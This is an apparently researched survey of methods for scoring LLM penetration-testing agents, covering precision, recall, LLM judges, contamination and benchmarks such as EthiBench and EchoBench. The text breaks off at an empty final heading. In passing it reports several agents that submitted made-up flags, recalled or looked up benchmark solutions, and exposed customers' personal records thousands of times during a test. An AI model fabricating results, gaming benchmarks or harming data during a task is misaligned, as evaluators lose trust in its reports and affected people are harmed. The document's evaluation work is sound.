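OWASP's method of scoring scanners depends on seven assumptions about the target, the tool and its report. All seven are weaker for agents, though several were never quite true of scanners either. The only measure that becomes impossible to calculate is the false-positive rate of an agent tested on an ordinary application, because nobody can count the harmless cases there. Precision and recall can still be used, but they take more work to calculate and more explanation to interpret.

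### Harmless cases can be counted

Each decoy in the OWASP Benchmark has its own page and label, so true negatives are easy to count. In an ordinary application, the evaluator would first have to decide what one harmless case is. Suppose an application has 200 inputs, ten of them with one flaw each, and an agent raises one false alarm on each of 15 others. If every input is a case, there are 190 harmless cases and the false-positive rate is 7.9%. If every combination of an input and one of the OWASP Benchmark's 11 categories is a case, there are 2,190 harmless cases and the rate is 0.7%. Neither definition is more correct, and some flaws fit neither, such as WackoPicko's reusable coupon, which belongs to a sequence of steps. The false-positive rate is therefore undefined, as are specificity and Youden's index, which depend on the same count.

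In *ABSENTIA*, Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) describe an LLM system that looks for broken access control in source code. They write that the safe code in real applications "cannot be enumerated", and they report a false-positive rate only on OWASP's suites. On real applications, they rerun the system on the version in which the developers fixed a known flaw, and count a false positive if it still reports that flaw. The system found 19 of 30 known flaws and wrongly reported two of them again after the fix. This check covers only one flaw per application, so it cannot reveal false alarms elsewhere.

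In tests of penetration-testing agents, the closest published substitute for a decoy is a harmless host. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) places vulnerable web applications alongside fully patched copies of WordPress and Gitea, a program for hosting code. The agent does not know how many of the applications are vulnerable. But only two of the seven tasks of this type include harmless hosts, and those two contain four of the 19 vulnerable hosts.

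Liu and colleagues conclude that harmless hosts severely impair agents' choice of targets, but their example cannot show this. Several models exploited a flaw when it was alone, and none exploited it in a task with three hosts. According to their own list, all three hosts were vulnerable, so the models may have struggled with several targets at once.

PACEbench awards points for flags, so an agent that attacks a harmless host loses time but no points. Liu and colleagues also report that many models submitted flags they had made up. The checker rejected these flags but deducted no points for them, whereas a scanner loses points for reporting an OWASP decoy.

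Precision can be calculated without counting harmless cases, but it falls when the target has more harmless places for each real flaw, as with the tool in OWASP's example. Targets also differ in difficulty. NetSPI's *Evaluating Autonomous Pentesting Tools* reports that the security company's trainee testers had an average F1 that ranged from 39% to 71% across five web applications. An agent with an F1 of 50% on every application would score above the trainees' average on one and below it on the other four.

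Losing the false-positive rate may not matter much, because researchers rarely used it even for conventional tools. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 static analysers, found 43 papers that used precision and only nine that used the false-positive rate. Tests of scanners on realistic sites such as WackoPicko also had no false-positive rate.

### The tool has a fixed list of checks

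A scanner normally sends the same tests to every input it reaches. If it misses a flaw on a page it reached, the likely cause is a missing or weak test. An agent decides what to try, so it may never look for a type of flaw that it could have found.

Duarte and colleagues compared their system with a general agent that used the same model. The applications had a median of 220 routes (combinations of an address and a request type). The general agent could take up to 200 turns to audit each application, but it used only 59 on average, and in 24 of the 30 runs it stopped because it considered itself finished. It found three of the 30 flaws. Their system, which made the model examine every route in turn, found 19. The model could therefore recognise broken access control more often than the general agent's result suggested. Both systems read source code, so the figures may not carry over to agents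 that test a site from outside.

Telling an agent to look more widely may not make it do so. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes CyBiasBench, a study of 630 sessions with five agents. Each agent concentrated on a few of ten attack families, whichever of four prompts it received.

Several groups have examined failed runs to find where agents go wrong. Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, first solved 30 of XBOW's challenges by hand. Their most elaborate agent had a separate planner, which identified the flaw in 23 of the 30, and the agent solved 19 of those. It therefore failed seven challenges because it did not recognise the flaw and four because it could not carry out the attack.

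The four included all three XSS challenges. The planner had recognised each flaw, but the agent had no browser to run the script in, so its success rate on XSS was zero. A client would still have wanted to read about all three flaws. In another run, a simpler agent found a way past a site's XSS filter by step 31, then used much of the rest of its 50 steps to search image files for the flag. Agents missed flaws in business logic, such as a purchase process open to abuse, because they mostly looked for standard technical faults.

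Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, classified 200 failed runs by five systems.

| What went wrong | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Missing tool or incorrect command | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| Forgot information found earlier | 18% |
| Committed to one approach too early | 16% |
| Kept exploring without attacking | 12% |
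| Completed separate steps but could not combine them | 12% |

Better tools can fix the first two problems, which make up 42% of the failures. When the researchers gave PentestGPT the tool instructions it lacked, it solved 38% of XBOW's challenges instead of 27%. The other four problems concern planning and memory. They caused 79% of failures on GOAD, the practice network, where an attack takes many steps, but only about a third on XBOW's shorter challenges.

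In Yu and colleagues' study, the systems had the flaw's CVE number from the start. Most failures occurred either in confirming which page or service was vulnerable or in triggering the exploit.

These studies disagree about the main weakness. Bouchari and colleagues think agents struggle most to recognise the flaw, while Deng and colleagues found that problems with tools and knowledge were more common on the same family of challenges. The two groups tested different agents and sorted failures differently, so neither result is likely to hold for every agent.

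Scanners skip tests too. Most of the scanners tested on WackoPicko apparently stopped testing the comment form once the preview page looked safe. A client doesn't care why a flaw is missing from the report, so recall means the same for an agent as for a scanner. But when an agent misses a class of flaws, an evaluator cannot infer that the agent is unable to find them. The log of the agent's actions usually shows whether it tried.

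### Findings have a fixed format and a class label

OWASP's scorecard program can match a scanner's findings automatically because each finding has an address and a type. An agent usually reports its findings in prose, so a person or another model has to decide which known flaw each one describes.

Some findings are too vague to match. NetSPI does not credit a general remark about access control unless the report also gives evidence about the page, user role and data involved. The answer list can also cause problems. Conde and colleagues warn that a broad entry makes it hard to tell whether the agent found that particular flaw, while a narrow one may exclude an agent that found it another way.

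Chains of flaws are harder to count. In one PACEbench task, an SQL injection flaw reveals a login for a second application, where a file-upload flaw lets the attacker run commands and reach a third application. An agent could report this as one break-in or as three flaws. Both reports would be true, so precision would be 100%, but recall on the three flaws could be 33% or 100%, depending on how the evaluator counts.

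Some flaws arise only from a combination of routes. Duarte and colleagues give the example of one route that stores a file under any name the user chooses and another that serves stored files without checking them. Each may be harmless alone, but together they let an attacker control what the site sends to visitors. An answer list with one address per flaw has no obvious way to record this.

Agents may also describe one flaw several times in different words. Suppose three of a report's four findings describe the same real flaw and the fourth is a false alarm. Counting the repeats as correct gives a precision of 75%, merging them gives 50%, and counting them as errors gives 25%.

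Scanners also report the same flaw more than once. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022) compared ways of testing a Java application and found that web scanners raised many times more alerts than there were vulnerabilities. It warns that different tools may not use the same counting rules. Scanners can also mislabel flaws, and Khalil counted one as missed because the scanner had given it the wrong type. But a program can often merge a scanner's repeated alerts by address and rule name, whereas it cannot merge an agent's three differently worded paragraphs about the same flaw that way.

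### The same test gives the same result

A scanner follows roughly the same steps each time, so evaluators have often published the result of a single scan. For agents, a single run can be misleading. Bouchari and colleagues ran three versions of their agent three times on each of 30 challenges. Each version solved 19 challenges at least once, but the simplest version solved only 12 of them in all three runs, while the one with a planner solved 16. The average success rates of these two versions were 50% and 59%, respectively.

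The variation between runs may be concentrated in a few cases. Duarte and colleagues ran their system five times on each of eight smaller applications, each with one known flaw. The result was the same every time on six of them. Average recall was 68%, but 75% if one success in five was enough and 50% if all five runs had to succeed.

Many agents also depend on a model hosted by its provider. If the provider changes or withdraws the model, or adds safeguards, later researchers may be unable to repeat the test. Safeguards can also affect a test while it is running. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5 and GPT-4o sometimes refused requests and returned empty plans. DeepSeek-R1 scored zero, and the researchers could not tell whether its safeguards or problems with the provider's service were responsible. Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by keeping a copy of a model with downloadable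 weights.

Scanners are not perfectly repeatable either. ZAP, for example, has crawled the OWASP Benchmark incompletely and frozen while scanning it. A scan can also change the application, so the next scan starts from a different state. But anyone with the scanner's old version and settings can usually run the same software years later.

### The answer list is complete

OWASP wrote the flaws in the OWASP Benchmark, so it knows where they are, although experts have disputed some labels. On a realistic application, an agent may find a real flaw that the annotators missed, and the evaluator will count it as a false alarm until someone checks it.

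An incomplete list of known flaws is most unfair to agents that look where the annotators did not. The report in the first section had 12 findings, 9 of which matched a list of 20 known flaws. If two of its three false alarms turned out to be real, the list would grow to 22, precision would rise from 75% to 92%, and recall would rise from 45% to 50%. Another agent that also started at 45% recall, but found neither of the new flaws, would fall to 41%.

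Duarte and colleagues avoided the problem by calculating recall from whether a tool reported one known flaw in each case, ignoring its other findings. An unlisted flaw therefore could not count against the tool, but the list could not be used to calculate precision. They measured precision separately, using another model that checked the findings against the code and confirmed 51% of them.

Conventional tools have the same problem. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (2026), which compares tools' reports with a public vulnerability database, warns that an unmatched report may be a real vulnerability not yet in the database. The problem is probably worse for agents, since they can report kinds of flaws that no scanner tests for.

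### The target is new to the tool

A model's training data may include a public target's code, its list of flaws and complete solutions. Researchers call this contamination. If it occurs, a high score may partly reflect memory.

CTFusion, a benchmark paper by Milner and colleagues, reports that agents solved 14.4% of the reused challenges in NYU CTF Bench but only 6.3% of challenges from live competitions. The gap gives a rough idea of how much memorisation could raise scores, though the live challenges may also have been harder. Giving an agent web search raised its score from 12.6% to 24.1%, and several of its flags came from solutions published online. Looking up answers is a separate problem from memorisation, and evaluators can prevent lookups by blocking web access.

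Milner and colleagues also traced how six models obtained flags in 240 challenges. Depending on the benchmark, between 62% and 87% of the flags followed an exploit visible in the record. Another 127 flags first appeared in a model's own reasoning. Human reviewers concluded that the models had worked out 115 of these and recalled nine from training.

Models therefore seem to have recalled few flags outright. But a model could recall how to solve a challenge and then carry out the attack, and the researchers' method might count this as a genuine solution. Generating a new flag for every run, as PACEbench does, prevents a model from recalling the flag but not from recalling how to solve the challenge.

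Deng and colleagues' agent compromised 12 of 13 older practice machines, but they acknowledge that public solutions may have inflated this result. In a live competition, the agent compromised ten of 13 new machines whose solutions were not yet public. This suggests that the agent did not depend on having seen the solutions, although the comparison does not measure the effect of public solutions because the machines differed in difficulty and the agent used a different model.

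Recognising a target from visible clues is different from having memorised its flaws. NetSPI notes that a page title, logo or certificate can reveal what an application is, and considers noticing this a legitimate skill. A human tester who recognises WordPress would also check for its known flaws. But an agent could do both, by recognising a training application from its name and then recalling the published list of its flaws. That recall would not help a client, whose own application has no such list. A run's log can show which clues the agent saw before it identified the target.

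Contamination could distort precision and recall even more than success rates. An agent normally has to make an attack work to pass an exploit check, but an agent scored on its written findings could achieve excellent precision and recall by copying out a memorised list of vulnerabilities without testing anything.

Scanner vendors can also tune their products to well-known targets such as the OWASP Benchmark, whose answers have been public for years. Tuning takes deliberate work, so the vendor knows about it, whereas a model's developer may not know that the training data included a particular solution.

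### The product is the thing tested

A scanner's score applies to one version of a product, while an agent's score depends on the model, the scaffold, the prompt, and the agent's time or spending limit. Deng and colleagues ran five scaffolds, including their own PentestGPT v2, on XBOW's 104 challenges. The table gives each scaffold's best result from three trials, with the models' extended reasoning turned on.

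| Scaffold | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPT | 50% | 51% | 45% |
| PentestGPT | 53% | 54% | 48% |
| VulnBot | 56% | 58% | 51% |
| PentestAgent | 61% | 60% | 54% |
| PentestGPT v2 | 85% | 91% | 79% |

Claude Opus 4.5 solved between 51% and 91% of the challenges depending on the scaffold, so knowing the model alone is little help in predicting the score. The researchers ran the other scaffolds with default settings, which may have exaggerated their own scaffold's lead. But with GPT-5.2, a stripped-down version of their agent solved 54% of the challenges, compared with 85% for the full version.

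In the tests by Bouchari and colleagues, the model mattered more than the scaffold. Their simplest scaffold solved 9 of 30 challenges with GPT-4.1 and 19 with GPT-5. More elaborate scaffolds also solved 19 with GPT-5. These results are compatible with the table, because how much the scaffold seems to matter depends on which scaffolds researchers compare. The four older scaffolds in the table differ much less from one another than from PentestGPT v2.

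Different limits on effort make scores harder to compare. Bouchari and colleagues stopped their own agents after 50 steps, Milner and colleagues allowed $3 per attempt, and Liu and colleagues allowed 80 or 150 steps, depending on the task. An agent that fails under one limit might succeed under another.

Settings also greatly affect scanners' scores, as Khalil found with Skipfish, and OWASP already asks anyone who publishes a score to disclose them. The same rule works for agents, but there is more to disclose, and an agent's parts often come from different companies. A vendor can replace the model inside its agent without changing the product's name, so a customer may buy a different combination of parts from the one that was scored.

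## What happens when agents are scored finding by finding?

EthiBench, a scoring method that Conde and colleagues released in May 2026, is the most detailed published attempt to measure agents' precision and recall. Most of these researchers work for Ethiack, a Portuguese company that sells its own LLM penetration tester. In their experiment, the best agent found slightly less than half of the known flaws in a single run, and about one in five of its findings was false.

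### Matching findings to known flaws

In EthiBench, security experts first list the target's known flaws, giving each a name, a type and a description. An LLM judge then compares every finding in a report with every entry on the list and decides whether the two describe the same flaw. A report with 40 findings on an application with 60 known flaws needs 2,400 comparisons. Next, a program pairs matching findings and entries, using each at most once. Finally, experts periodically review the findings that matched nothing, add any real flaws to the list, and rescore the reports.

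The third step is needed because the judge may link one finding to several entries, or several findings to one entry. Suppose the list contains two SQL injection flaws, one in the login form and one on the search page, and an agent reports three findings.

| Finding | Matches the login flaw? | Matches the search flaw? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The site is open to SQL injection" | Yes | Yes | True positive (search) |
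| "The login form passes text to the database unchecked" | Yes | No | True positive (login) |
| "Anyone can log in by typing database code as a username" | Yes | No | Duplicate |

EthiBench matches findings to flaws with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, which finds the arrangement with the most pairs. Here it pairs the first finding with the search flaw and one of the other two with the login flaw, so the report has two true positives. If the program took the findings in order and matched the first one to the login flaw, the other two would have nothing left to match, and the report would get credit for only one flaw.

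The third finding counts as neither a true positive nor a false positive, so precision is 2/2, or 100%. Repeating a finding therefore doesn't change an agent's score, although a client would still have to read the repeats. EthiBench reports the number of duplicates separately, and Claude Code, the agent with the best F1, had relatively many.

The method can also give vague findings too much credit. In the example, the first finding earned credit for the search flaw without mentioning the search page. Conde and colleagues acknowledge that an apparent duplicate may be a vague finding or a badly written entry, and recommend that experts check for both.

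### Can a model judge the findings?

Security researchers tested the judge on 50 findings they had already checked by hand. Half were real, each matching a different entry on the list, and half were false alarms. Four small, cheap models judged the set three times each. GPT-5.4 Mini made about one mistake per attempt, typically calling a real finding a duplicate, and the researchers chose it for the experiment.

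One mistake in 50 findings is a good result, but it is compatible with a long-run error rate of up to about 11%. The sample also contained no real duplicates, so it did not test how the method handles them. Conde writes in *Evaluating Pentesting Agents for the Real-World* (2026) that the team needed several attempts to find a suitable model, prompt and format for the list. Testing the judge on new findings from other applications would better show whether it works elsewhere.

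If the judge fails to recognise a real finding, the finding counts as a false positive and the flaw as a false negative, so both precision and recall fall. The judge also reads only the description and does not repeat the attack, so an agent could get credit for a flaw it guessed correctly but never confirmed.

The judge needs separate findings, but some agents, such as PentAGI, write a single long report. Conde and colleagues therefore had one model extract PentAGI's findings and another check that the report supported each of them. This extra step can introduce errors. *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a student project by Ho at Stanford, also used models to match reports to known flaws. The extraction could split a report into too many findings, so Ho calls the resulting estimate of precision "conservative and noisy".

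Ho's recall figures are more useful. Four models matched 28 of 84 possible findings, or 33%, across a business website and a simulated water-treatment plant. The website had 11 known flaws, of which GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found eight, Claude Haiku seven, Qwen3 one and Gemini Flash Lite none. Precision and recall don't measure harm done during testing. The two best models exposed customers' personal records thousands of times, and the site was working in only 65% of the checks during Claude Haiku's run.

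### Nine set-ups on three applications

Conde and colleagues used three practice applications with 108 known flaws in total: 60 in vuln-bank, 28 in paygoat, and 20 in xben-090. They removed clues that vuln-bank was meant to be insecure. For example, they changed its name from "Vulnerable Bank" to "Bank" and deleted lists of vulnerabilities from the application.

The researchers tested Strix and PentAGI, two open-source penetration testers, each with four models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek v3.1. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, with Sonnet 4.6. Each of the nine set-ups tested each application three times, always on a fresh copy. Strix and PentAGI received only the application's web address and an instruction to find and exploit all its vulnerabilities. Claude Code also needed instructions about its role and the format of its findings.

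The paper reports a precision of 81.24% for Claude Code and gives the differences between the four set-ups with the best F1. The differences are in percentage points, since they add up correctly from one pair to the next. The other figures below are estimates calculated from these numbers.

| Set-up | Real flaws per run (of 108) | False alarms per run | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
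| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 49 | 11 | 81% | 45% | 0.58 |
| PentAGI, Sonnet 4.6 | 47 | 20 | 70% | 44% | 0.53 |
| PentAGI, GPT-5.4 | 32 | 7 | 82% | 30% | 0.43 |
| Strix, Sonnet 4.6 | 28 | 1 | 95% | 26% | 0.41 |

With Sonnet 4.6, PentAGI's recall was 17.28 points higher than Strix's, and its precision was 25.70 points lower. In each run, PentAGI found about 19 more real flaws and raised about 19 more false alarms. Many clients would accept one extra false alarm for each extra flaw. PentAGI scored 12.35 points higher on F1, but the two were nearly equal on F0.5, which gives precision more weight.

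No set-up found every known flaw in a single run, and Claude Code missed more than half. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) reports a similar limit for five open-source agents on 50 web vulnerabilities. Their recall levelled off at about 50% when they had to find the flaws themselves, but they could exploit up to 90% of the flaws when told about them.

EthiBench also has a severity score, which gives 50 points for finding a critical flaw and 3 for a minor one. PentAGI had the highest severity score, even though Claude Code had a higher F1. Claude Code found the widest range of CWE types and was the cheapest and fastest. The set-ups with DeepSeek and Qwen generally reported fewer findings and missed more flaws.

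These models have since been superseded. Ethiack's *Strategy is Key* gives results for newer ones running inside Hackian, the company's own agent. With Claude Opus 5, Hackian had a precision of about 95% and an F1 of about 80%. Those figures imply a recall of about 69%, so it would still miss about three flaws in ten in a typical run. Ethiack had updated the list of flaws by then, so these results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

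The company also tested pairings in which Opus 5 did the planning and another model carried out the work. The gaps between models shrank greatly, and GPT-5.6 Terra, which had scored lowest when it did both jobs, improved the most. Its low recall had apparently come more from poor decisions about where to look than from an inability to carry out attacks. Two of the pairings came within a few points of Opus 5's F1 at about half the cost.

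### Whose targets and whose list?

Ethiack later reported that its agent Hackian, which does not appear in the paper, had the best F1 under the same method. With Sonnet 4.6, Hackian beat Claude Code by 12.28 points. In *AI Pentesting Benchmarks Are So Bad, We Made a New One*, the company admits that readers should distrust the claim "our agent wins on our benchmark". It has published the method, the targets and the list of flaws so that others can repeat the test.

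Publication makes scoring errors easier to catch, but an agent developed together with a benchmark still has an advantage on it. Ethiack uses the method to guide its work on Hackian, so Hackian may be better suited to these applications than to others, just as a scanner may be tuned to the OWASP Benchmark. This is less of a problem for the Strix, PentAGI and Claude Code results because Ethiack does not sell those agents.

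Three applications are too few to rank agents in general, as Ethiack acknowledges. Vuln-bank contains 56% of the flaws, so it strongly affects overall recall. The order of the agents can also change from one application to another. All three applications are public, so contamination is possible even with the word "Vulnerable" removed.

The list of flaws came partly from earlier experiments with agents, whose discoveries could be added once an expert had confirmed them. Flaws that every agent and annotator missed are not on the list, so true recall may be lower than the reported figures. The same problem arises when ground truth is pooled from several scanners.

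### Merging several runs

Because agents' results vary between runs, EthiBench calculates both a single-run average and a cumulative score. For the cumulative score, it pools the findings from all three runs and repeats the one-to-one pairing, so a flaw found in every run counts once.

Merging the runs nearly doubled the recall of Strix with Sonnet 4.6, from about a quarter of the known flaws to about half, while its precision stayed comparatively high. It had the best cumulative F0.5 of any set-up. PentAGI with the same model gained much less. Its false alarms accumulated, so its precision fell sharply, and its F0.5 was lower than the average for single runs.

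Ethiack's *Evaluating Pentesting Agents for the Real-World Part 2* explains the difference using xben-090. On that application, 75% of the flaws PentAGI found appeared in all three of its runs, so running it again turned up little new. Strix's runs overlapped much less. Since both agents used Sonnet 4.6, the scaffold must account for much of the difference in how widely they searched.

However, part of PentAGI's decline may come from the counting rule. According to Conde and colleagues' documentation for the code, the program doesn't remove repeated findings before it merges the runs. A repeated real flaw counts as a duplicate and doesn't affect precision, but a repeated false alarm counts as a false positive every time.

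Two imaginary agents each report seven real flaws and three false alarms per run on an application with 30 known flaws. The steady agent reports the same ten findings every run, while the varied agent reports ten new ones each time.

| | Real flaws | Duplicates | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run of either agent | 7 | 0 | 3 | 70% | 23% |
| Steady agent, three runs merged | 7 | 14 | 9 | 44% | 23% |
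| Varied agent, three runs merged | 21 | 0 | 9 | 70% | 70% |

The steady agent's precision falls to 44% although it has made no new mistakes. A reader who had dismissed its three false alarms after the first run could quickly dismiss them again. If the program counted each distinct false alarm once, precision would stay at 70%. The repeated runs would still waste money, but they would not have made the agent's reports less reliable.

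The same comparison of runs can help a client decide whether to pay for another test. After three runs, Hackian's F1 rose from about 80% to 90% with Opus 5 but fell with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which found many flaws and also raised many false alarms.

EthiBench can also show when an agent made each finding during a run. The number of real flaws Claude Code found rose fairly steadily on all three applications, which suggests it might have found more with more time. On paygoat, its false alarms increased quickly in the second half of some runs. In one of those runs, the number of real flaws had begun to level off by then, so stopping earlier would have saved money and produced a report with fewer false alarms.

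Repeated tests on many applications are expensive, so Ethiack looked for a smaller set of targets that would give similar results. In past tests of Hackian, results from a set costing about 40% as much had a correlation of more than 0.8 with the full results. That may be good enough for frequent checks during development, but the smaller set could easily reverse the ranking of two agents with similar scores.

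### How much can three runs show?

Conde and colleagues give two statistics for each comparison between set-ups. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two set-ups were equally good on average, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as statistically significant. Cohen's d is the gap divided by the typical variation between runs, and a value above 0.8 conventionally counts as a large effect.

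With Sonnet 4.6, PentAGI and Strix differed in F1 by 12.35 points (p = 0.0577, d = 2.168). Ethiack argues that someone who relied on the p-value alone would dismiss a real difference as noise. Ethiack is right that a p-value just above 0.05 does not show that the agents are equally good, but the large d does not prove that the difference is real.

The p-value and d both come from the same six F1 scores, three for each agent. With samples of this size, the p-value is calculated from d multiplied by about 1.22, so d adds almost no independent evidence. The usual threshold of 0.8 is also too easy to pass with so few runs, because two equally good agents would exceed it, in one direction or the other, in almost four comparisons out of ten. Small samples also tend to exaggerate d, and a standard correction would reduce it from 2.168 to about 1.7.

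The 95% confidence interval for PentAGI's lead in F1 on these applications runs from about −1 to 25 points, so the true lead could be negligible or large. The evidence is stronger that PentAGI had higher recall (p = 0.0116) and lower precision (p = 0.0276). These p-values still need some caution, because the paper compares six pairs of set-ups on four measures, and about one of those 24 comparisons would be significant by chance even if all the set-ups were equally good.

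Running an agent more times makes its measured success rate more reliable. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four models 100 times each on a machine with three vulnerable services. Earlier studies typically used between one and ten runs. GPT-4o-mini exploited all three services in 56 of its runs. In a test of only three runs, an agent with that success rate would score 0% or 100% about one time in four. Even with 100 runs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way.

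Erdem's study also shows that evaluators need a rule for interrupted runs. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 61 of its 100 runs, and the other 39 stopped early because the provider's servers were overloaded. Its success rate was therefore 61% if interrupted runs count as failures and 100% if they are excluded. The higher rate is a better measure of the model, though a customer would have experienced the lower one.

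More runs on the same three applications would reduce the uncertainty about those results, but would not show whether PentAGI also has higher recall than Strix on other applications.

### EchoBench's comparison with trainees

A recall of 45% is hard to interpret without knowing what a person would have found. NetSPI's EchoBench therefore compares agents with the company's trainee testers. It covers 184 known findings in five web applications, three public and two private. The trainees prepared for six months before testing these applications.

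On average across the five applications, 64.6% of the trainees' findings were valid (precision), and they found 57.9% of the known flaws (recall). Claude Code had higher precision and lower recall on EthiBench, but the applications and the rules for accepting findings differed, so these results do not show whether it is better or worse than a trainee.

EchoBench divides an agent's result by the trainees' result on the same application, so a ratio of 1 means that they did equally well. It does this for four components:

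- Finding fidelity (F) compares their F1 scores.
- Difficulty reach (D) compares their recall on easy, moderate and hard findings.
- OWASP breadth (O) compares their recall in each relevant OWASP category.
- Repeatability (Q) compares the F1 scores of their weaker attempts, using the lower quartile. An agent's failed or unusable runs count as zero.

NetSPI combines the components with a geometric mean, S = (F × D × O × Q)^(1/4). It calculates S separately for the public and private applications, then takes 100 × √(S_public × S_private) as the final score.

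Suppose an agent's components are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2 on both groups of applications. Its score would be 70 with an ordinary average, but it is 60 with the geometric mean because its weaker runs are so poor. If any component were zero, the whole score would be zero.

Scoring each difficulty level separately also matters, because 117 of the 173 findings with a difficulty rating are easy and only 16 are hard. An agent that found all the easy flaws but no others would have 68% recall on these findings. That is higher than the trainees' average recall on the full list, even though the agent would have missed every flaw that required much investigation.

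The first version gives an agent no extra credit for beating the trainees, so the maximum score is 100. A score of 100 means only that the agent at least matched the trainees on every component, and the trainees missed many flaws. NetSPI also sells penetration tests, but it plans to publish the component scores and the agent's settings with each overall score so that readers can apply their own weights.

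EthiBench and EchoBench could rank an agent differently if its results vary between runs. Such an agent can have excellent cumulative recall because it finds different flaws each time, but any poor runs will lower its repeatability score. A client who plans a single test has more reason to care about repeatability, while one who tests every week may benefit from the variety.

NetSPI also plans to report results for repeated attempts separately, using three measures. The first will score an agent's best report, chosen by comparing all its reports with the hidden answers, which a real client could not do. The second will score one final report that the agent submits within a fixed budget, without seeing the answers. The third will combine all the reports and count each real flaw and each distinct false alarm once, so the steady agent's three mistakes would not be counted nine times.

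By August 2026, NetSPI had published the trainees' EchoBench results, which provide a useful human baseline, but had not published scores for agents. It said it still needed to do more repeated runs and finish matching the trainees' reports to the list.

### Direct comparisons with scanners

Researchers have compared LLMs with web scanners more often on prepared test cases than on whole applications. In *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades* (2026), Sun, Yao and colleagues used 200 cases from two training applications, DVWA and WebGoat. The attack worked in 87 cases, and the other 113 contained no real vulnerability. The precision and Youden's index below are calculated from the study's counts.

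| Tool | Real cases found (of 87) | False alarms (of 113) | Precision | Recall | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burp Suite Pro | 70 | 21 | 77% | 80% | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84 | 56 | 60% | 97% | 0.47 |
| GLM-5.2 | 87 | 67 | 56% | 100% | 0.41 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 83 | 65 | 56% | 95% | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87 | 71 | 55% | 100% | 0.37 |
| Qwen-Max | 87 | 76 | 53% | 100% | 0.33 |
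| GLM-4 | 87 | 96 | 48% | 100% | 0.15 |

All six models found more real cases than Burp, but even the best of them raised more than twice as many false alarms. GLM-4 flagged 183 of the 200 cases, so it was nearly as useless as a tool that flags everything. It ties for first on recall but ranks last on Youden's index.

The models judged cases that the researchers had prepared, so they did not have to explore an application as an agent would. Their near-perfect recall is therefore weak evidence of how many flaws they would find on their own. The correct answers also required some judgement, as the people labelling the cases disagreed about 21 of them and had to settle on an answer.

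*An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern with 117 attacks and 75 harmless cases. Four LLMs detected 95% to 98% of the attacks and flagged 28% to 40% of the harmless cases. Burp detected 89% with no false alarms. ZAP detected 77% and flagged 75% of the harmless cases, mainly because of general warnings about DVWA's framework.

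The scanners' results show how much false-positive rates depend on the test. Burp's rate was 18.6% in one study and zero in the other. ZAP did worse than any of the LLMs here, although it had raised very few false alarms on most categories of the OWASP Benchmark. Neither study supports a general claim that scanners raise fewer false alarms than LLMs.

One way to combine the tools is to have a model check a scanner's findings. Sun and colleagues repeated the request behind each of Burp's 91 findings and asked GLM-4 whether the response showed a real flaw. With the best instructions, GLM-4 removed 10 of the 21 false alarms but also rejected 16 of the 70 real findings. Precision rose from 77% to 83%, but recall fell from 80% to 62%. F1, which weights the two equally, fell from 0.79 to 0.71.

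The effect varied greatly by flaw type. GLM-4 removed 10 of 12 false SQL injection findings but kept only 5 of 18 real ones. It kept every real command injection and file inclusion finding but removed none of the false ones. A database error can appear with both real and false findings, so reading one response may not be enough to tell them apart.

Results also depended on whether the model checked findings one at a time. Burp had grouped the 91 findings into about 30 alerts, some of which contained both real and false findings. When a model had to accept or reject a whole alert, it could not remove a false finding without losing the real ones grouped with it. At best, judging whole alerts removed nine false alarms but left recall at only 52%. With so few false alarms, small differences between the two approaches are uncertain.

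An agent that can explore a running application can test a suspicion by sending another request, instead of only rereading one response. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, compared its agent Neo with Claude Code and two conventional tools, Snyk and Invicti, on three applications written by AI coding tools. Neo could test the running applications, while Claude Code only reviewed their code. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.6. The company's researchers checked 115 different findings by hand and calculated a "verified rate", which is the same as precision.

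According to ProjectDiscovery, the two LLM tools found many serious flaws that the conventional tools missed. Neo found more real flaws than Claude Code with fewer false alarms, which the company attributes to Neo's ability to test ideas on a running application. That explanation is plausible because both tools used the same underlying model, but their scaffolds also differed. ProjectDiscovery built the applications, reviewed the findings and sells Neo.

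Tests on source code give some independent evidence that LLM agents can beat conventional tools on both precision and recall. In *RealVuln* (2026), an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a precision of 78.5% and a recall of 49.8%, while the rule-based tools were low on both. An agent using Grok 3 had higher precision, 83.7%, but a recall of only 19.7%. These tools read code instead of testing a website, so the results may not apply to web scanners.

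Some vendors now compare agents only with other agents. Aikido had the consultancy Doyensec compare its agent with XBOW's on two applications chosen at random from 442. Two researchers checked each finding. Aikido's agent reported 49 real flaws and XBOW's reported 31, with "false positive rates" of 4% and 3%. These rates are apparently false alarms as a share of all findings, since two false alarms for Aikido and one for XBOW would give those percentages.

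Both agents were therefore very precise, but their recall is unknown. Together they found between 49 flaws, if Aikido's agent found everything XBOW's did, and 80, if their findings didn't overlap. Aikido's pooled recall could be anywhere from 61% to 100%, and XBOW's from 39% to 63%. Their true recall could be lower, because a pooled ground truth omits any flaws that all the agents missed.

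## How accurate and complete are agents' reports on live systems?

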